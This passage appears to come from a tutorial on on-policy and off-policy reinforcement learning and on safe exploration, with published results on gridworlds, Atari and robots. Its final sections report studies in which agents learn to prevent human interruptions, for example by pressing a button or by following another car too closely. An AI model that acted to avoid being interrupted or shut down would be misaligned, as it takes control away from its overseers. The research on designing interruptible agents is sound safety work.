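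Expected SARSA avoids both problems. Each time the program samples a record, it recalculates the average over next actions from the current network and the current ε, so the target is −13.35 however old the record is. The program needs only the four items that Q-learning stores. The first action in the record can come from any policy, because Q(s, a) is the value of taking that action regardless of why it was chosen. Two sources of error remain. The buffer still contains states that the current agent may rarely visit, and these affect the shared weights. Targets that span several steps also include rewards that depend on the old actions after the first step.

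The policy used in the update target can greatly affect what a network learns, even when the data stay the same. In *Language-Conditioned Offline RL for Multi-Robot Navigation*, Morad, Blumenkamp and colleagues (2024) recorded 5,400 moves by one robot choosing uniformly among nine actions. They combined these moves into data for a team of robots and trained networks with different policies in the Expected SARSA target. In simulation, the uniform and softmax targets brought the robots closer to their goals, with fewer collisions, than the greedy target used in Q-learning.

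In real-world tests, the softmax version solved 9 of 10 unfamiliar tasks with three robots and 18 of 20 with five. The three robots had no collisions in 40 minutes, and the five had two minor scrapes in 20 minutes. The Q-learning version drove the robots to the edge of the arena and kept them there. Morad and colleagues attribute much of the difference to overestimated values, a common failure when a network learns from a fixed dataset, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of caution.

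### Averaging over exploration or recording the intended action

Shani and colleagues built two exploration-conscious versions of Double DQN, a variant of DQN in which one copy of the network picks the best next action and an older copy estimates that action's value. The *expected* version stores the action the agent executed and averages over exploration in the target. This makes it Expected SARSA with replay, except for the second copy of the network.

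The *surrogate* version keeps the ordinary Double DQN target but stores in the buffer the action the agent *chose* before the random draw, even if the agent then did something else. If the agent chooses "right" on the example square and the draw sends it over the cliff, the buffer records that "right" led to −100. After many records, the value of choosing "right" approaches −12.35, as in the surrogate problem earlier.

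This needs almost no new code, but the agent always chooses the greedy action, so the buffer contains no direct evidence about the other actions. In the tabular case, Shani and colleagues fixed this by updating the other actions from a second table, and they proved that this method converges. On Atari they used the simple version, without a proof that it converges. Changing ε is also a problem, because each record reflects the slip rate when the agent made it, and the program can't recalculate the record for a new rate.

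### Results on Atari games and simulated robots

In 2019, the researchers tested both versions on five Atari games where one wrong action can end the episode, as on the cliff. They used ε = 0.01 in training and 0.001 in testing, and left all other settings at their defaults. The table gives the average scores.

| Game | Training: Double DQN | Training: expected | Training: surrogate | Test: Double DQN | Test: expected | Test: surrogate |
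|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 350 | 356 | 357 | 402 | 390 | 392 |
| Fishing Derby | −45 | −35 | −8 | −37 | −19 | −3 |
| Frostbite | 1,191 | 794 | 1,908 | 1,720 | 1,638 | 2,686 |
| Qbert | 13,221 | 13,431 | 14,240 | 15,627 | 15,780 | 16,082 |
| Riverraid | 8,602 | 8,811 | 11,476 | 9,049 | 9,491 | 12,846 |

The surrogate version scored highest in every game except Breakout in the test phase. In Riverraid it beat Double DQN by a third during training, far outside the 90% confidence intervals. The expected version's gains were all small enough that the confidence intervals overlapped. Its only clear difference was in Frostbite, where it scored a third lower during training.

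These results are hard to attribute to caution. Both versions aim at the same exploration-conscious policy, yet in Frostbite one scored 794 and the other 1,908. The correction for exploration is also small at ε = 0.01, only 0.235 points on the example square. The surrogate version's advantage probably comes partly from how the network learns from the altered records, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the changed objective.

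The second set of tests used six tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, such as making a simulated body run or balance. The baseline was DDPG, in which one network outputs a continuous action and another estimates its value. The agent explored by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to its actions, and the results were averages over 10 random seeds. The expected version averages the value estimate over several samples of noise, and the surrogate version stores the action before noise is added.

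Both versions scored higher than DDPG on all six tasks in training, although on Hopper, a one-legged robot, the expected version's lead was only 1,866 to 1,864. The surrogate version raised the score on HalfCheetah, a running task, from 2,255 to 3,848. Without noise, both versions still led on five tasks, but DDPG led slightly on Hopper, with 3,099 against 3,071 and 3,037. The theory doesn't guarantee an improvement when Gaussian noise stops, but scores rose for all three methods. These results are stronger evidence than those from Atari, because the expected version gained too and the noise was large enough to matter.

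### Expected SARSA in a distributional network

*ES-C51* (2025) applies the Expected SARSA update to C51, a network that predicts a probability for each of a fixed set of possible returns instead of one average. Standard C51 builds its target from the return distribution of the best next action. ES-C51 mixes the distributions of all next actions, weighted by the softmax policy the agent follows. Its replay buffer doesn't store the next action, and the program recalculates the weights for every sample.

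Mixing the actions' return distributions is mainly meant to improve stability. If two actions have the same average return but different spreads, the greedy action can switch back and forth between them, and under C51's usual rule each switch changes the target distribution for the previous state. Mixing smooths out these changes.

For a fair comparison, the baseline, QL-C51, used the same softmax exploration and differed only in its target. The temperature fell linearly from 1 to 0.01 over roughly the first three quarters of training. The tests covered two classic control tasks and ten Atari games, each game in a deterministic and a stochastic version, with 10 seeds per method.

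ES-C51 had the higher average over the last 10% of episodes in 16 of the 22 environments. The difference was statistically significant in 8 of these, while QL-C51 was significantly better in 3 others. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the score rose from 377 to 465, but in stochastic Amidar it fell from 19.1 to 12.2. The largest percentage gain, 44% in deterministic Qbert, had a p-value of 0.92, so it is probably noise. Many of the agents were weak players. Average Riverraid scores, for example, ranged from 1,800 to 2,215, compared with 8,602 for the Double DQN baseline in 2019, although the set-ups differ.

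*ES-C51* is good evidence that Expected SARSA works in a modern network, but it doesn't test whether the network keeps away from danger. It measured reward and running time, but not accidents or how close the agents came to hazards. Its exploration rule, Boltzmann exploration, also makes SARSA-like caution unlikely by the end of training. On the example square, the probability of "down" under this rule is practically zero even at a temperature of 1, and the average target is −11.4, compared with −13.35 under ε-greedy exploration. At a temperature of 0.01, the target is practically the same as Q-learning's.

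### Policy-gradient methods

*Policy-gradient* methods train a network that outputs the probability of each action, and adjust it to increase the policy's average return. In on-policy methods such as TRPO and A3C, the agent explores by sampling actions from these probabilities. Falls caused by exploration lower that return, so these methods, like SARSA, account for their own exploration. DDPG doesn't, because its target assumes actions without noise. Shani and colleagues could therefore improve it by changing the target or the stored action.

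Unlike an ε-greedy agent, a policy-gradient agent can also learn to make fewer accidental moves. In the ten-square corridor, if it lowers the probability of stepping into the pit from 0.025 to 0.001 per square, the expected return of the edge path rises from −31.1 to −10.9. The detour's return is −14, so the agent does better to learn to walk steadily along the edge.

Programmers often limit this by rewarding *entropy*, a measure of how random the policy is. Shani and colleagues note that fixing ε or the size of the Gaussian noise is equivalent to keeping the entropy above some minimum. But an entropy bonus doesn't control which actions stay likely, so the agent can still make the fatal one rare. A fixed minimum probability for every action prevents that. The 2025 study of stochastic shortest path problems used such a minimum in its policy-gradient method, an ε-softmax policy with ε = 0.1,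 and reports no chattering where linear SARSA chattered. With four actions, this policy has at least a 2.5% chance of stepping into the pit on each square, so the detour remains the better route in the corridor.

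## Checking whether the caution amounts to safety

An exploring agent that takes the detour in the corridor falls less often than one that walks along the pit. Anyone relying on this caution elsewhere needs to check whether the agent has met the hazard, whether a good average return is enough, whether the danger comes from the agent's own random moves, and whether anything besides exploration changes its actions.

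### Has the agent met the hazard?

SARSA learns about a pit only by falling into it, and until then its value for stepping in is whatever the programmer put in the table. If every move earns a reward of −1, starting the table at zero is optimistic, and the agent soon chooses to step into the pit because that untried move has a higher value than the moves it has tried. The table stores the values for each square separately, so the agent also steps in from every other edge square that it visits a few times.

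With less tempting starting values, the agent still needs many falls to learn to take the detour. Suppose an Expected SARSA agent with ε = 0.1 and step size α = 0.1 enters the ten-square corridor, and its table initially values "down" as if it were another step forward. A fall lowers the value of "down" on one square by at most 9.9 points. The agent picks that action 2.5% of the time, so each fall lowers the corridor's estimated value by at most 0.25 points. The agent must fall at least 17 times before the total reduction exceeds the 4 points it would lose by taking the detour. With α = 1, two falls are enough, but a real robot may not survive the first.

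*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a task for this problem, called island navigation. A robot has to cross an island to a goal, and it breaks if it enters the water. At every step the agent receives its distance from the nearest water, which it should keep above zero even while it is learning. The researchers trained two neural-network agents for a million steps each: A2C, an on-policy policy-gradient method, and Rainbow, an off-policy extension of DQN. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times, because neither algorithm could use the distance as a constraint. The researchers didn't test SARSA, but A2C also accounts for its own exploration, and that did not prevent the accidents.

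A hazard can also move after training. In the same suite's "lava world", the agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, and the researchers then shift the bridge up or down by one square. Reaching the goal earns +50, but in the shifted version Rainbow's average return was −72.5 and A2C's −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until the episode ended.

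SARSA's caution can give some protection against such a shift. If the cliff in the standard grid rose by one row after training, the edge route would lead into it, while the route along the top row would still have a free row between it and the cliff. But the agent has this margin only if the longer route gave a higher return during training.

An agent can even meet a hazard thousands of times without learning to avoid it, if the reward doesn't reflect the harm. In another of the gridworlds, an agent that takes the short route to the goal pushes a box into a position from which it can't be moved back. The researchers penalised this in a hidden score but not in the reward. A2C and Rainbow earned high rewards but did badly on the hidden score. SARSA wouldn't solve this problem, because it too learns only from the rewards the agent receives.

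If even the first fall is unacceptable, the designer can't rely on learned values to prevent it. One option is to restrict what the agent may do. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learns FrozenLake, a grid of ice with holes in it, entirely from behaviour that stays within a set of safe states. Both this method and ordinary Q-learning learned better policies than the behaviour they were trained on, but the new method converged faster and with less variation. An agent can therefore learn a good route without falling, as long as someone can supply safe behaviour to learn from.

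The restriction also has to stay in place after training. Suppose a rule in the program stops the agent from choosing "down" beside the pit. The corridor is then worth −10 even to an exploring agent, so SARSA learns to walk along the edge. If someone later removes the rule and the agent still explores at ε = 0.1, the same route is worth −31.1. The table doesn't reflect this danger, because its entry for "down" still holds the starting value.

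*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) deals with a harder case, in which the agent can't stop when it is in danger. In both simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and flying a drone, the agent fails if it does nothing. The researchers first train a *safety policy* to return the system to a stable state, then train a second policy to reach goals. The safety policy takes over whenever the predicted recovery time is too long. The prediction is deliberately pessimistic because it averages only the worst 10% of estimated outcomes.

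The agent made at most 27 mistakes in any of 12 runs of 500,000 steps with the cart, and at most 7 in any of 9 runs of a million steps with the drone. Some runs on each task had none. The protection reduced how often the agent reached its goals on the cart task, to about 70%, compared with 98% for a standard method without a safety policy. When the researchers made the safety policy take over earlier, the agent made no mistakes in any cart run but reached few goals.

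The results also depended heavily on the first phase. One safety policy for the cart led to no mistakes in three runs, while the worst led to more than 25. Each safety policy had trained for at least 2 million steps in a simulator, where it could fail without damage. The method therefore moves most of the falls into simulation. Whether it protects a real machine depends on how well the simulator matches that machine. These experiments don't test this, because the second phase was simulated too.

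### Is a good average enough?

SARSA can look averse to risk when it is only comparing averages. Suppose the agent can take an exit beside the ten-square corridor and lose exactly 20 points. At ε = 0.1 the corridor's average return is −31.1, so SARSA chooses the certain loss, as a risk-averse person would. If taking the exit loses 35 points instead, SARSA enters the corridor and falls on 22% of its attempts.

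The corridor's return is between −100 and −109 after a fall and −10 on the other 78% of attempts, with a standard deviation of about 39 points. SARSA's action values leave out this spread. A learner that maximised the average of its worst 10% of outcomes would value the corridor at about −107, so it would choose the exit for almost any return above that.

The designer should first check whether the penalty matches the harm a fall does. If that harm is worth more than 100 points, the penalty should be larger, and above about 117 SARSA also takes the exit when doing so loses 35 points. Changing the penalty is less useful when the risk comes from rewards that vary unpredictably around an ordinary average. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) includes a maze in which the shortest path crosses a square with a random reward between −20 and +20. The average reward on that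 square is about the same as on any other, so an agent that maximises expected reward has no reason to avoid it. Three risk-averse algorithms learned to take the longer path.

Shahrooei and Baheri (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, tested SARSA on a similar problem. In their 10 × 10 grid, an ordinary move earns −1 and a move onto a "slippery" square earns a random reward between −12 and +10. Plain SARSA visited the slippery squares often, and more than Q-learning did. If all rewards in that range are equally likely, a slippery square also earns −1 on average, so avoiding it would do little to raise SARSA's expected return. The visits therefore don't show that SARSA failed to maximise that return.

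They compared both algorithms with a risk-averse version of SARSA, which chooses actions by

Q(s, a) − βU(s, a)

Here U(s, a) measures how unpredictable the action is, and β sets its weight. To calculate U, the program turns the current action values in a state into one probability distribution over the actions and the update targets into another. It then uses *optimal transport*, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement of probability. An action gets a high U if it accounts for a large share of the mismatch between the two distributions. The agent avoids such an action unless its value is well above the others.

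On the slippery grid, the average return was −12.0 for the risk-averse version, −13.4 for Q-learning and −15.7 for plain SARSA. The standard deviations were between 13 and 17 points, so the three methods' returns overlapped a great deal.

The second test was a cliff task with traps. Once the agent enters a trap, it can only move down, towards the cliff. The agent receives a reward of 101 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 49 for falling. The table gives the average number of failures.

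| Grid | SARSA | Q-learning | Risk-averse SARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 7, low uncertainty | 72.7 | 61.5 | 21.7 |
| 10 × 7, high uncertainty | 196.9 | 77.6 | 30.1 |
| 30 × 21, high uncertainty | 523.6 | 362.7 | 196.5 |

Plain SARSA failed most often on all three grids, despite its reputation for caution. Noise in its sampled targets may be part of the reason. But Shahrooei and Baheri don't state the exploration rate, so readers can't work out which route SARSA should have learned.

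The paper's text and figures also disagree. The text says that on the first grid the risk-averse version reduced failures by 35% compared with SARSA and by 30% compared with Q-learning, but the failure counts give reductions of 70% and 65%. It also says most of SARSA's episodes ended without reaching the goal. Yet SARSA's average return over the last 20 episodes on that grid was 72, which is possible only if at least four in five of those episodes succeeded. The description may apply to earlier training.

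The three algorithms rank in the same order on every grid, which suggests that avoiding unpredictable actions reduces failures in tasks like these. The size of the benefit is less certain, and the benefit almost disappeared in a third test, where a rover couldn't see the obstacles directly. Collisions fell by 5% in the easiest version and 1% in a harder one, and on the largest map the two methods had the same average number of collisions.

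### Does the danger come from the agent's own random moves?

According to Rawat, the difference between SARSA and Q-learning matters when exploration can do harm. Both algorithms account for danger in the environment itself, as they did with the robot's faulty motor.

If the floor of the corridor is icy and 2.5% of forward steps slide into the pit, Q-learning values the corridor at −31.1, the same as SARSA does on a dry floor with ε = 0.1. If SARSA explores at that rate on the icy floor, slipping and exploration both cause falls, and its value for the corridor drops to −47.4. Q-learning now takes any detour of up to 21 extra steps, and SARSA takes any detour of up to 37.

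*Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* includes a cliff task of this kind. On each of the ten squares beside the cliff, a move to the left or right has a 20% chance of sliding over the edge, so an agent crossing all ten would fall 89% of the time. The best route on average is therefore the middle lane, even for an agent that never explores. If an agent moves away from the edge in such a task, on-policy learning isn't necessarily the cause.

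An agent that accounts for slips can still choose a route where they may happen. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cliff grid with a 2% chance of slipping in the row nearest the cliff and a penalty of 30 for a fall. Across 10 runs, ordinary Q-learning favoured the short route beside the cliff. Two risk-averse methods moved further from the cliff when their risk parameter was set to 10. At 0.0001, one of them behaved much like ordinary Q-learning.

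A designer can find out where a SARSA agent's caution comes from by training it from scratch at two exploration rates, such as 0.1 and 0.01, running Q-learning on the same task, and comparing the greedy routes. If both SARSA runs and Q-learning choose the safer route, the caution probably comes from the environment and will still be justified when exploration stops. If SARSA chooses that route only at ε = 0.1, the agent's own random moves are the reason, and further learning at a lower rate can remove the caution. The runs have to start from scratch because, as in the corridor, an agent whose exploration rate is gradually reduced may stay on its old route.

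### What else changes the agent's actions?

An agent may depart from its intended actions because it is exploring, because it is damaged, or because a human operator has taken control. SARSA learns from what actually happens, which helps when the agent is damaged but can distort learning when an operator takes control.

Leike and colleagues' "whisky and gold" task is an example of self-inflicted damage. Reaching the gold gives +50 and ends the episode, and each move subtracts 1. On the way, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for +5, but this raises its exploration rate to 0.9. With four actions, it then takes its greedy action only 32.5% of the time and each other action 22.5% of the time. In a long straight passage, it advances a tenth of a square per move on average, so five squares take about 50 moves. Even if a wall directly behind the agent stops it drifting back, five squares take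 about 31 moves. The agent loses much more from the delay than the 5 points it gains from the drink.

Q-learning's target is calculated as if the agent will act perfectly after the drink, so the whisky appears to add 5 points with no downside. In the experiment, Rainbow drank the whisky with its usual Q-learning target but learned to avoid it with SARSA's target. This difference appeared only when Rainbow was restricted to one-step targets. With three-step targets, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky even without the SARSA update, because those targets include rewards from moves the agent actually made while drunk.

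Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, looked more closely at which part of the update matters. They used tables instead of neural networks and a smaller version of the task, in which the drunk agent's random moves tend to lead away from the goal. Two versions of SARSA took part:

- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the next action that the agent really carries out, whatever caused it.
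- *Virtual Sarsa* draws a next action from the agent's own policy, which doesn't include the effect of the drink.

After 100 million steps, Empirical Sarsa avoided the whisky, while Virtual Sarsa and Q-learning both drank it. Both versions of SARSA are on-policy, so the distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning doesn't explain the result. The result depends on whether the update target includes the change the whisky makes to the agent's actions. Drawing a separate action for the update is harmless on the ordinary cliff, where that action and the one taken come from the same policy, but after the whisky the separate draw misses the change.

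Q-learning can also learn to avoid the whisky if the program records the intended action, as in the surrogate method for neural networks. Langlois and Everitt point out that this works only when the change to the action depends on the current state and the intended action, not on the agent's whole policy.

When humans interrupt an agent, the designer usually wants it *not* to learn from the interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can earn a reward of 0.6 by sorting boxes in a warehouse or 1 by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and the operator then shuts the robot down and carries it in to protect it. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so a robot that learns from the interruptions comes to prefer staying indoors, even though the operator didn't mean to discourage it from fetching boxes.

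Orseau and Armstrong show that interruptions don't affect what Q-learning eventually learns, as long as the interruptions work by overriding the agent's actions and still let it try every action in every state infinitely often. The usual convergence conditions must also hold, including a finite number of states and suitable step sizes. Interruptions can affect what SARSA learns because the next action in its target can be one that the operator imposed. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by drawing that action from the agent's own policy, as Virtual Sarsa does.

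Leike and colleagues tested the same issue with a robot that has to pass a point where it may be stopped. It can prevent this by making a detour to a button. A2C learned to use the button, while Rainbow was indifferent to the interruptions, as the theory predicts. Langlois and Everitt repeated the test with their tabular agents and found the following behaviour in the two tasks:

| Next action in the update target | Drinks the whisky | Learns to prevent interruptions |
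|---|---|---|
| Best action (Q-learning) | Yes | No |
| Action carried out (Empirical Sarsa) | No | Yes |
| Action drawn from the agent's own policy (Virtual Sarsa) | Yes | No |

None of the three does the right thing in both tasks, because each either accounts for all changes to its actions or ignores them all. The designer has to decide which changes the agent should learn from. Expected SARSA allows this because the designer chooses the weights in its target. For example, the designer could use an exploration rate of 0.9 for states after the drink and leave out the operator's interventions. The values should then account for the whisky but not the interruptions, though neither group tested this combination.

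If an operator watches an agent in the ten-square corridor and catches nine out of ten slips, pushing it forward each time, SARSA values the edge at −12.3 and prefers it to the 4-step detour, at −14. Once the operator leaves, the edge is worth −31.1 to an agent that keeps exploring at ε = 0.1. Expected SARSA, weighted by the agent's own ε-greedy policy, would value the edge at −31.1 throughout and keep to the detour. It would still need the operator to miss an occasional slip so that it could learn the penalty for falling.

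These results apply to a single agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The driver in front sometimes takes over and brakes, but not when the second car is too close, for fear of a collision. Braking slows both cars, so the second car learns to prevent it by following too closely. Giving each car an algorithm that ignores its own interruptions doesn't solve this, because the second car is learning from the first car's interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that the problem can be avoided under certain conditions if the cars observe each other's actions. If they can't, they need a signal when an interruption occurs so that they can discard the affected experience.
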